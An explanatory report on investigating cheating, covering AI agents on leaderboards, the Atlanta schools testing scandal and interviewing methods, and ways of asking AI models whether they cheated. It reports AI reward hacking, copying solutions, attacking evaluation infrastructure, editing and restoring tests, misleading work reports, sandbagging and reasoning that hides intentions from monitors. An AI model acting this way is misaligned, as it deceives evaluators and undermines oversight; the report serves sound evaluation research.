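Terminal-Bench also described less clear-cut cases. An earlier version of OB-1 had changed the time limits, and OpenBlock said it had not known this was forbidden. Another agent, Pilot, had uploaded the files used to grade each task. Its maker, QuantFlow, said this was an accidental leftover from its own testing software. Terminal-Bench removed Pilot but invited QuantFlow to submit again. A third agent, ForgeCode, began each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it copied a solution from the internet into that file. Terminal-Bench gave those runs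 a score of zero and did not change the scores of the others.

ForgeCode's case shows why it can be hard to tell whether the model or the people who submitted the agent are responsible. The harness required the notes, but the model may have filled them with somebody else's solution on its own. Terminal-Bench calls it "cheating" when the people submitting an agent change the test or give the agent task-specific information, and "reward hacking" when the model exploits a loophole on its own. Cheating leads to removal, and reward hacking leads to a zero for the run. Terminal-Bench listed ForgeCode under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking.

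There is also a grey area between helping an agent and giving it the answers. OB-1's software included eight guides to particular kinds of task, as well as the recorded solutions. Monk Z thought guides like these would be defensible if a company disclosed them. A general introduction to a programming language seems fair, but a guide that recommends a method known to work on one particular test task is much closer to a recording of the exact solution, which clearly isn't fair.

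Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run and plans to have an AI judge read them all. Submitters can challenge the judge's verdicts. This review should catch many agents that look up solutions, but it will miss failed attempts to cheat, since failing runs don't require transcripts. It also relies on transcripts that the submitter could have edited.

A leaderboard can avoid this problem by running the agents itself on new tasks. Suppose an agent scores 80 percent on the public tasks and 52 percent on new ones, while the same model in a plain harness scores 50 and 47 percent. The new tasks are apparently a little harder, which accounts for about three points of the agent's 28-point fall. Most of the rest probably comes from something in the agent's harness that works only on the public tasks, so an investigator would know to look there.

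## Interviewing people and weighing admissions

An AI agent leaves a transcript of what it did, but a teacher who secretly changes students' answers does not. Erasure marks can lead an investigator to the right classroom, but the investigator usually has to interview people to learn who changed the answers and who gave them access to the sheets. Some of those interviewed will lie, and a few may confess to things they didn't do.

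### Planning the interviews

In the earlier power company example, sixty technicians could open a folder containing the answer key, and the log shows that one technician's account opened it. It is better to interview people at the edge of events before that technician, because the investigator still knows too little to recognise a false answer. The clerk who manages the folder and the proctor who watched the exams, for example, can explain who normally uses the folder and whether colleagues share passwords. The later interviews should follow quickly, since news of the first ones will spread.

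Georgia's governor appointed three special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, to look into cheating in Atlanta's public schools. According to their report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, they first interviewed the district's top officials to learn how testing worked and which documents to ask for. They then questioned staff at the suspicious schools. Near the end, when they knew enough to challenge the officials, they interviewed most of them again.

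Before the interviews start, the investigator should write down details that only a person involved would know, and keep them out of the questions. Suppose the leaked key gives a wrong answer to question 17. If a technician admits using the key and mentions that mistake without prompting, the admission is probably true. If the interviewer has already asked about "the mistake in question 17", the technician's knowledge of it can't be used to check the admission. It helps to keep a list of what the interviewers have told each person.

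Interviewers should ask open questions before they reveal evidence. The interviewer might ask the technician to describe how he prepared for the exam, from the Monday onwards, and show him the log entry only after he has finished. If he has said he never accessed the folder, he then has to explain the contradiction. If he sees the log first, he can invent a story to fit it, such as that he was looking for the exam timetable. Asking first also helps an innocent technician who really was looking for the timetable, because his explanation is more believable if he gives it unprompted, before anyone accuses him.

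Two matching accounts are good evidence only if the people giving them didn't agree on a story beforehand, so the investigator should interview them separately and ask each whom they have talked to. In Atlanta, one principal told his teachers to "just stick to the story and it will go away." At another school, the principal asked a teacher to tell him if anyone contacted her about the investigation, and a colleague of his asked four teachers for copies of their subpoenas.

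The record should cover the whole interview, including the questions, because a signed statement doesn't show who first mentioned each detail. Washington (2012) describes a hearing at which Atlanta's school district was trying to dismiss a teacher who had allegedly admitted prompting his pupils. He said state agents had badgered him. One agent's tape recorder had failed, but she had recorded the interview on her phone, so the tribunal could listen to it. In another case, district lawyers claimed to have a tape of a teacher's confession but never produced it. The tribunal cleared her, according to WSB-TV's *APS teacher cleared of cheating charges*. Its decision covered only whether she kept her job, so prosecutors could still charge her.

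### Seeking information or a confession

Police interviewing has two main styles, accusatorial and information-gathering (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*). An accusatorial interviewer assumes that the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. The Reid Technique, the method American police most commonly learn, is the standard example. It relies partly on spotting lies from behaviour such as avoiding eye contact. The interviewer may refuse to accept denials, exaggerate the evidence or invent some, all of which psychologists call maximisation. In minimisation, the gentler counterpart, the interviewer offers sympathy and excuses and suggests that the matter isn't very serious.

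An information-gathering interviewer tries to get a full, checkable account, whether or not it includes a confession. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Norway have adopted the PEACE model, which is named after its stages: planning and preparation, engaging the person and explaining the ground rules, obtaining an account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer builds rapport and brings in evidence late, to test what the person has already said.

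Studies of real interrogations can't show which style is better, because they measure how often people confess but not how often the confessions are true. The protocol for the 2024 review lists this as the main weakness of field research. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling who is guilty.

#### Students accused of cheating

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) studied confessions to cheating among American undergraduates. They paired each student with a partner who secretly worked for them, and told the two to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In half the sessions, the partner asked for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and most students gave her the answer. In the other half she didn't ask, so the student was innocent.

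An experimenter who didn't know which kind of session it was then took the student aside. He said that the two had given the same wrong answer and accused the student of sharing it. He also said that the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating. He asked the student to sign a confession, and repeated the request up to three more times if the student refused.

The rest of what he said varied at random. Some students heard minimising remarks, such as that they surely hadn't realised what a big deal it was. He offered others a deal. If they signed, they would keep their credit for the day and come back for one more session without credit. If they refused, the professor would come in and handle the matter as he saw fit. A third group got both treatments and a fourth got neither.

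We calculated the last column of the table for this report, using the published rates. It gives the share of confessions that would be true if one in five suspects were guilty.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Confessions that are true, if 1 in 5 is guilty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46% | 6% | 66% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 53% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 34% |

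Using minimisation and the deal together almost doubled the rate of true confessions and multiplied the rate of false ones by seven. An investigator who only counted confessions would think the method worked very well. The students' own sense of pressure didn't give much warning either. Innocent students reported more pressure when the experimenter used minimisation, but guilty ones did not, and the deal made no clear difference to how much pressure either group felt.

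The exact figures are uncertain. The analysis covered 296 students in eight groups of about 37, so the 6 percent who confessed falsely without any tactic were only about two people. The difference between the tactics' effects on guilty and innocent students was also not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that both tactics increase both true and false confessions, but weaker evidence about how much less reliable they make a confession. The offence was a small kindness to another student, and Russano and colleagues expected that fewer people would confess where the consequences were serious.

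#### Later experiments

Catlin and colleagues combined 29 experiments, published between 1996 and 2023, in which the researchers knew who was guilty. The odds that an innocent person would confess were 4.4 times as high under accusatorial questioning as under information-gathering questioning (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 11). If 10 percent of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33 percent would confess in an accusatorial one, with a plausible range of 16 to 55 percent.

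The review found no sign that accusatorial methods expose many more guilty people, a benefit that might still have made them worth considering. Guilty people confessed somewhat less often under accusatorial methods than under information-gathering, though this difference could be due to chance. Information-gathering also produced more true confessions than simply asking people whether they did it, with about the same rate of false ones. In a more detailed analysis, bluffing about evidence drew fewer true confessions and more false ones than information-gathering did.

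Most of the participants were American college students, and the reviewers warn that researchers may not have published some unfavourable results. A teacher with a job and a mortgage at stake could well behave differently from a student facing an annoyed professor. But investigators have no reason, on this evidence, to prefer the accusatorial style, which also does more harm to innocent people.

### What an admission is worth

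Interviewers are poor at telling a true confession from a false one by watching it. In one experiment that Catlin and colleagues describe, prisoners recorded one confession to their own crime and one to a crime they had not committed. Police officers who saw the recordings were more confident than college students but no more accurate.

An admission therefore needs to be corroborated by independent evidence. The best corroboration comes from checking a detail in the admission that the investigator didn't already know. For example, if the technician says that he printed the key on the second-floor printer at nine in the evening, a matching job in the printer's log supports his admission. The admission gains no such support if he merely agrees that he opened the folder at the time the interviewer mentioned.

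A confession can also distort the evidence used to test it. Catlin and colleagues cite research in which knowing about a confession influenced fingerprint examiners and the interpretation of DNA tests. Analysts comparing handwriting or counting erasures should therefore not know who has confessed. Investigators are also likely to stop following other leads after a confession, which is a serious mistake if the person who confessed was one of several people involved or was covering for someone.

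Denials are weak evidence too. When Russano and colleagues used no interrogation tactic, 54 percent of guilty students and 94 percent of innocent ones refused to confess. At those rates, if half of the suspects were guilty, a denial would lower the chance that a suspect was guilty only from 50 to 36 percent. A denial is more informative if it includes checkable claims, such as where the person was on the day of the exam.

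Silence is harder to interpret. Six Atlanta principals refused to answer any questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that civil proceedings in Georgia treat such a refusal as an implied admission. That legal rule determines who bears the risk of silence, but silence is weak evidence of what happened, since a careful lawyer may well tell an innocent client to say nothing.

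### Leniency and compelled statements

People who know about cheating are often involved in it, and they have reason to keep quiet unless the investigator can offer them something. The governor told Atlanta's investigators that teachers who testified honestly should not face prosecution. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that, according to officials, truthful teachers were not targets for criminal charges but administrators might be, and lying to an agent could bring up to five years in prison.

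This offer was safer than the deal in the students' experiment because it rewarded truthful answers, including denials. But a teacher whose class had an implausibly high number of erasures might doubt that an agent would believe a denial, and could then see a false confession as safer than risking a charge of lying.

Leniency for junior staff also gives them a reason to blame their superiors. At the dismissal hearing of an employee named Bullock, several teachers said he had handed them completed tests and expected them to correct the answers. The district's lawyer argued that the teachers had no incentive to lie because they had already lost their jobs, according to Education Week (2012). That is a fair point about their testimony at the hearing, but it is less persuasive about their first statements to investigators, when they could still lose their jobs and face charges.

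An amnesty extends leniency to everyone who comes forward by a certain date. The power company could promise not to discipline any technician who explains within two weeks how they got the answers. It could still withdraw those technicians' results and make them take a new exam. The company might then learn how far the answer key had spread, which no interview with a single suspect would reveal. But it would give up the chance to punish people who deserved it, and technicians who expected another amnesty might cheat next time.

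Anyone who makes such a promise has to say exactly what it covers, because an employer can't bind a prosecutor or a licensing board. In Atlanta, the promise covered prosecution but did not protect anyone's job. Damany Lewis, a teacher who gave agents one of the most detailed admissions, was the first of the named educators the district fired, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta fires first teacher in cheating scandal* reports.

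#### When an employer demands an answer

An employer can also threaten to fire staff who refuse to answer questions. In the United States, this creates a problem for any later prosecution of public employees. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers accused of fixing tickets had given statements after being told they could lose their jobs if they refused. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot use statements that government employees make under such compulsion, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution explains.

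A school district that compels its teachers to speak may therefore get the facts it needs to repair its tests and discipline staff, but prosecutors may be unable to use what the teachers said. Before the first interview, the district has to decide whether getting those facts matters more than preserving evidence for prosecution. The rule concerns government employees, so it would not normally restrict a private firm questioning its own staff.

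In the Atlanta cheating case, defendants argued that the special investigators and state agents had coerced their statements. Judge Jerry Baxter first indicated that he agreed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which would have been a severe setback for the prosecution. He then ruled that nobody had expressly threatened the defendants with dismissal during their interviews. Times Free Press' *Georgia judge won't toss Atlanta cheating case* adds that he left open whether they had believed they would lose their jobs. Investigators could have avoided most of the argument by starting each interview with a clear written statement of whether people had to answer and how prosecutors could use what they said.

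### The Atlanta schools

Atlanta's schools went through several inquiries into cheating before one produced any admissions. The cheating was on the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, an annual multiple-choice exam for Georgia's pupils that helped determine whether a school met federal standards.

#### The earlier inquiries

In late 2005 and early 2006, the district received three complaints about Parks Middle School and its new principal, Christopher Waller. One alleged that teachers had given pupils "tips" for a state writing test that practically revealed the topic. The tips were to practise writing about an unfair rule, and the test topic was an unfair law.

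The district hired an outside investigator, Reginal Dukes. Thirteen pupils told him they knew about the tips, and most said their teachers had told them to practise that question. Dukes concluded that somebody had coached the pupils on the real topic. Pupils mentioned one language arts teacher most often, but he couldn't establish how that teacher had obtained the topic.

Dukes told Wilson and colleagues that he presented his findings to Beverly Hall, the superintendent, and that she asked whether he had direct proof or a confession. He had no confession, and the district took no action against Waller over the cheating. Hall denied attending the meeting, but Dukes's billing records listed her as present. Wilson and colleagues disclosed that Dukes had once been a client of a law firm that worked on the governor's investigation, but the billing records dated from 2006.

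If only a confession counts as proof, cheaters can end an inquiry by staying silent. The share of Parks's eighth-graders who passed mathematics rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 86 percent in 2006, and Hall publicly praised Waller.

A second inquiry concerned suspicious retests at Deerwood Academy in 2008. In July 2009, Hall wrote to the state that an outside lawyer had finished investigating the cheating charge and found no evidence that anyone had altered answers. The lawyer was still trying to interview key witnesses, and had told Hall's deputy that a draft of the letter was wrong. The lawyer later reported that there had been no cheating, but only after the district had repeatedly asked for changes to her report.

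In February 2010, the state published the erasure analysis described earlier, which put 51 percent of Atlanta's elementary and middle schools in its category of severe concern. The governor ordered an investigation, and the city's school board appointed a Blue Ribbon Commission to carry it out. The board's own chair insisted on joining it. The commission hired KPMG, which sent interviewers to 58 schools.

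Nobody admitted anything to KPMG's interviewers. They didn't have the erasure data, so they couldn't ask a teacher why her class had so many corrected answers. Hall's chief of staff later said the questions had been superficial and the lack of confessions was no surprise. The interviewers did notice that many staff feared losing their jobs if they reported violations, which should have made everyone cautious about the denials.

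In its August 2010 report, the commission found no evidence of centrally coordinated cheating, but it suspected cheating at 12 schools in particular and recommended further investigation of 108 educators. Hall called this a vindication. The commission's chairman privately disagreed and had described the first draft as "garbage", according to testimony obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Hall then reported the 108 educators to the state's licensing body without investigating them further. The only ground for reporting most of them was a high score on a statistical index that nobody Wilson and colleagues spoke to at the district could explain.

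#### The governor's investigators

The governor rejected the commission's work and appointed Wilson, Bowers and Hyde later that month. They had far more people and more power than the commission. Atlanta magazine's *The Big Break* counts over fifty agents of the Georgia Bureau of Investigation and eight lawyers and paralegals. In ten months the team conducted more than 2,100 interviews and reviewed over 800,000 documents. It found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools it examined and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed.

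KPMG had got no confessions from mostly the same schools only months earlier. Unlike KPMG, the new interviewers had the erasure data, didn't report to the district, and could both threaten people with a felony charge for lying and offer teachers protection from prosecution. Nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most, and some staff may have been readier to talk the second time. The commission's lack of confessions had been almost worthless as evidence that staff were honest.

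Education Week (2012) reports that the three men's investigation in Dougherty County produced 18 admissions from more than 650 interviews. Some of the interviews included lie-detector tests. Lie detectors measure signs of stress, which an honest teacher is also likely to show when accused.

In both places, the team used the erasure data to decide whom to question first. In Atlanta, the data was also new to the school staff being interviewed, because the district had never shown it to them. Wilson and colleagues found that other people had altered answer sheets from some teachers' classes without those teachers' knowledge. Only the interviews could establish who had been in the room and how they got in.

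#### Parks Middle School

The state had flagged 89.5 percent of classrooms at Parks, the highest share in Georgia. The team interviewed 59 people there, and seven teachers confessed.

Lewis said that Waller had asked him in 2006 whether he could "get into something undetected". Lewis opened the plastic wrapping around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied them, and resealed the plastic with a lighter. After the pupils had taken the test, he and other teachers spent an hour or two a day changing answers. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed it, so they waited until he was out. Once, in 2009, Waller took the coordinator to a retirement lunch. Lewis photographed the coordinator's office before touching anything so that he could put everything back in place.

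The seven confessions support each other on the main points. Several teachers independently described changing answers in or near the coordinator's office, and most said that Waller or his close colleagues had directed them. Their accounts also fit the drop in classrooms flagged for erasures, from 51 in 2009 to 3 in 2010, when the state was watching.

The seven accounts differ on details. Lewis, for example, said a colleague was among the teachers erasing answers in 2009, but that colleague remembered going to the room and leaving the answers alone because he didn't trust everyone there. Honest memories of events on several afternoons over four years can be expected to differ somewhat, and identical accounts would have been more suspicious.

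Waller denied everything. He said he was wealthy enough not to risk his integrity for a principal's salary, that he was a minister of the church, and that he had been away during the 2009 tests. The team could check only the last claim, and several teachers said he had been there. The team also secretly monitored a call and a meeting in which he said the investigators had "nothing", but an innocent man might have said that too. The case against him rested on the number of separate accounts, including those of teachers who had refused to cheat and had no confession to bargain with.

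The evidence against some of his staff was weaker. Wilson and colleagues concluded that one teacher had cheated, although she denied it, and the only evidence they describe is a coworker's statement that she had handed over a copy of the test. The coworker had confessed and had no obvious reason to invent this, but one uncorroborated statement from a participant is a weak basis for publicly naming someone as a cheat. The investigators were more careful with the testing coordinator. Only Waller had implicated him, and they cleared him because everyone else described elaborate efforts to keep him from finding out about the cheating.

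The interviews also revealed motives that erasure counts could not. Teachers across the district most often blamed the score targets, which rose each time a school met them, and many said they feared punishment if they failed or complained.

#### People named without a confession

Of the 178 educators, 96 had not confessed. At eight of the 44 schools where the team found cheating, nobody confessed and the team counted only the principal. The team wrote that all 178 cheated, but also that the 38 principals among them were either involved or should have known. The total therefore doesn't distinguish educators who cheated from principals who only should have known about it.

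Four of the principals later returned to work for the district, in jobs outside schools. The district's settlements with three of them said it had been "unable to introduce admissible evidence sufficient to establish" wrongdoing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. A letter to the fourth also said there was too little evidence. Their lawyers argued that the statistics had implicated people who did nothing wrong. One suggested that pupils had made the erasures themselves, by marking the options they wanted to rule out and erasing the marks later.

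Bowers replied that a principal should "absolutely" answer for strong statistical evidence of cheating at the school. At two of the four schools, the state had flagged more than 70 percent of classrooms, which a habit of ruling out options is unlikely to explain. But the erasures don't prove that the principal took part or knew, though they might justify removing a principal for poor supervision. The settlements did not establish innocence either. Erroll Davis, the superintendent at the time, said he was confident only that "either a case couldn't be made or one was made and found insufficient".

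All but about two dozen of the educators named in the investigation eventually resigned, retired or were dismissed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. This figure isn't a reliable count of the guilty, since an innocent person may resign to avoid a hearing.

#### The trial and its aftermath

In 2013, prosecutors indicted 35 educators, including Hall, on charges that included racketeering, false statements and influencing witnesses. They based the racketeering charges partly on bonuses that schools and staff had received for meeting score targets, as Education Week's *What Trump's Prosecution in Georgia Has in Common With the Atlanta Schools* (2023) explains. Hall, who had denied any wrongdoing, died in 2015 without standing trial.

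Most of the others pleaded guilty, and twelve went to trial. Education Week (2015) reported in April that the jury had convicted eleven of them of racketeering. Baxter sentenced three senior administrators to seven years in prison but soon reduced their sentences to three years. On the day of sentencing, two defendants admitted guilt and eight still said they were innocent, according to Cook, Niesse and Tagami.

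Critics of the prosecutions objected to the use of a law that Education Week (2015) describes as typically reserved for organised crime. The education historian Diane Ravitch (2024), writing as an advocate in *The case of Shani Robinson wrongly accused of cheating in Atlanta*, also disputes the guilt of one of the teachers. A reader can accept that cheating was widespread and still think that racketeering charges were excessive, or that the jury was wrong about an individual.

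FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal* reports that the last five defendants, who had been asking for a new trial, agreed to admit guilt and apologise publicly in exchange for staying out of prison. One cried as she apologised. The apologies may have been sincere, but an innocent person facing a prison sentence would also have had strong reason to accept those terms. The case against the five therefore still depends on the evidence the jury heard in 2015.

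## Asking an AI system whether it cheated

After a test, an evaluator can ask an AI model whether it cheated, much as Atlanta's investigators asked teachers. AISI's study of cheating by leading models, published in July 2026, included such questions.

### Five models in AISI's hacking tests

AISI gave the models hacking tasks that, like CAISI's puzzles, require finding a hidden string of text called a flag. It defined cheating as any shortcut outside a task's stated scope or against its rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

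An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in every run, then labelled each run and the individual actions in it. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the monitor may still have missed some attempts, but this assumes that few false alarms remain.

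The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The percentages below also appear in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives the count for GPT-5.4. The other counts can be calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
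| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three standard errors and is probably not due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons are weaker if several runs attempted the same task.

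AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, but five models from two developers are too few to rule out a modest trend. AISI thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal. That is plausible, but AISI did not vary the training to test it.

The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer and attacked systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on. In one case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

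These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in the published results.

### What the models answered

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not consistently acknowledge the attempts AISI had detected. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Even when models acknowledged an action, they often described it as allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

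A model can acknowledge an action without calling it wrong, and some press coverage blurred this distinction. The Next Web wrote that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong", and The Decoder claimed in a heading that models rarely admit to cheating. But a model that reports searching for the flag online, and adds that it thought this was permitted, has admitted the fact an investigator most needs. Whether it thinks it broke the rules matters less, especially if the rules were unclear, as some of CAISI's were.

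Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found models much more open about cheating. The programming tasks in the study had altered tests that no correct program could pass, so any pass was cheating. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models passed such tasks 55 times, always by adding a special case to satisfy the faulty test. After each pass, Ghosh asked the model, with the whole conversation still available to it, to write a final report telling the user what it had changed, why, and "anything they should know". The models named the special case in all 55 reports.

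Without that request, the models disclosed very little. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus did not mention the special case in any of their 52 cheating runs. They mostly wrote no messages to the user, so this silence isn't good evidence that they were hiding something.

Several differences might explain why the models Ghosh tested were more forthcoming than those AISI tested. Ghosh asked for an account of the work, while AISI asked about suspicious or cheating actions, which a model can answer wrongly if it misreads the rules. A special case is also easy to find in a short program, whereas a forbidden command may be one of hundreds in a long hacking attempt. Ghosh tested models from a single developer on one kind of cheating, so the perfect score may not hold for other developers' models or other kinds of cheating.

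A report can also describe an action accurately but hide its importance. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Ghosh counted nine runs as disclosed because the model had edited a contradictory test and said so. In some of those runs, the model reported that it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". A user who read that would have little reason to suspect that the model had changed the test because its program could not pass it.

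In ordinary work, an AI system may admit a false claim only when a user objects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent conceded that a claim was inaccurate or unsupported. One agent had reported fixing a database's setup, but its code discarded all the database commands it was supposed to run. Such cases help show what false reports look like, but they cannot show how often agents make false claims that nobody challenges, or how often they stand by false claims when challenged.

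### What the written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. Unlike an interview answer, the chain of thought comes before anyone asks about cheating, so an investigator's question cannot have suggested its contents.

AISI found that the models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases. The model varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, and may write none. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40 percent of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

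When the reasoning discusses the rules, it can help distinguish misunderstanding from disregard. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it, which makes misunderstanding unlikely. A less clear case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which once questioned whether using a particular software interface would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action. It may not have recognised that the second action broke the rules too.

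The absence of evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning shows much less than its presence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a model's instructions. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. Ghosh cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 percent of two kinds of cheating, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60 percent. But when the researchers trained a model too heavily against the monitor, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer has penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If so, reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is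 even weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own violations. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a second output, which OpenAI calls a confession even when the model reports no violations. In this output, the model lists the instructions and objectives that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

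During training, a separate AI judge scores the confession only on whether it is honest, meaning complete and accurate. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model whose answer tricked the grader keeps that reward and can earn another for admitting the trick.

In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words, which helped it fool a weak grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. As training continued, the model learned to fool the grader, so the grader judged the letters less accurately. The confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak judge scored them, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures on this task.

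#### How much the confessions miss

Across tests intended to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average "false negative" rate of 4.4 percent, defining a false negative as the model not complying with its instructions and then not confessing. By that definition, the rate is a share of all runs, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. The model failed to confess to about 9 percent of its violations if it broke its instructions in half the runs, and to 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth.

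OpenAI charts the false alarms, where the model complied but confessed anyway, but doesn't state an average rate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, gives some reassurance. When the misbehaviour the researchers were looking for had not occurred, even a model without confession training usually denied it or didn't mention it. The training mainly helped when the model had misbehaved, by making it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective.

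OpenAI attributes most of the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that the evaluator did not think to ask about. In one test, the instructions said that the developer would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 percent. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay under the limit.

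#### Whether honesty stays the easiest answer

Barak and colleagues argue that a model will learn to confess honestly because honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, training will favour fooling the grader. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, training will favour an honest admission as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge seems likely to do so when the cheating is crude, since the model can point to the exact line where it tricked the test.

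When cheating is subtle, training can instead favour saying nothing about it. This would happen if, for example, the judge noticed hidden tampering only one time in 100 but misunderstood an honest explanation one time in ten. The model could also list a few minor faults and leave out the serious one. So the method may work worst on the cheating that transcript monitors are also most likely to miss. Outside evaluators normally can't add this training to another company's model.

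#### Admitting to hidden instructions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler kind of training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which a user asks whether the model's previous answer was true and the model replies honestly. They then tested whether it would admit to secret instructions in unrelated tasks. In one task, a user wanted to book travel, and the model had hidden instructions to use only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and to keep this secret.

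Before the training, the model never admitted to a hidden objective. Afterwards, it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means it admitted to every hidden objective and never claimed one that didn't exist. In runs without a hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one 0 to 1 percent of the time.

The model was admitting to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. Depending on the task, it completed its secret objective in 45 to 100 percent of runs, so an investigator who treated an admission as proof of the act would sometimes be wrong. The model's instructions also contained the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help reveal a shortcut the model chose for itself.

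### How questioning a model differs from interviewing a person

An evaluator can return a model to the same point in a conversation and ask it the same question thousands of times. A person would remember the earlier questions and might stick to one story. Li and colleagues asked each question 10 times per transcript and accepted a detail of the secret objective only if it appeared in at least half of the answers. Repetition reduces the effect of random variation, but a model that misreads a rule may give the same wrong answer every time.

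The wording and order of the questions can also affect the answer. Interviewers do best to start with open questions when talking to people, but Li and colleagues got more information from their trained model by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking open ones. When they removed the multiple-choice question and made the next one more open, the model denied or refused more often. An evaluator can try both orders on copies of the same conversation.

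#### Remembering and rereading

Unlike a teacher, who can remember changing an answer sheet, a model asked about cheating in a new conversation without the transcript usually has no record of the run, so its answer is only a guess. If the model is given the transcript, it can check for cheating in the same way as any other reader.

Philosophers use the term privileged access for knowledge of one's own mind that others cannot get in the same way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person can feel but others must infer from signs such as facial expression. The same paper discusses a model that could identify its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, from a sentence it had just written. This apparent self-knowledge may have been a guess based on the kind of sentence it had written, because a model asked for a "factual"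 sentence generally reported a low temperature.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the wider evidence as mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about which sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

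Barak and colleagues point out that a model confessing in the same conversation as the original task can still draw on its internal processing from that task, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet tested whether this access makes a model more accurate about its own transcripts than about other models'.

An evaluator can run a similar test by giving the same transcript to the model that produced it and to a different model. This resembles the method of *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which compares a model's report about itself with another model's judgement based on the same text. If the second model finds the cheating just as often, the first model's admission is about as strong as evidence as a flag from another monitor. Even if the first model does better, the gap could come from other differences between the two models, as *Language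 Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns.

The transcript also makes admissions harder to corroborate. An investigator can check a person's confession against details only someone involved would know, but a model with the transcript can repeat any detail in it. Corroboration has to come from a separate record. In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet changed a test so it would pass, ran it and restored the original. The final files contained no trace of the edit, but a log outside the model's reach had recorded it.

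#### Suggestion and leniency

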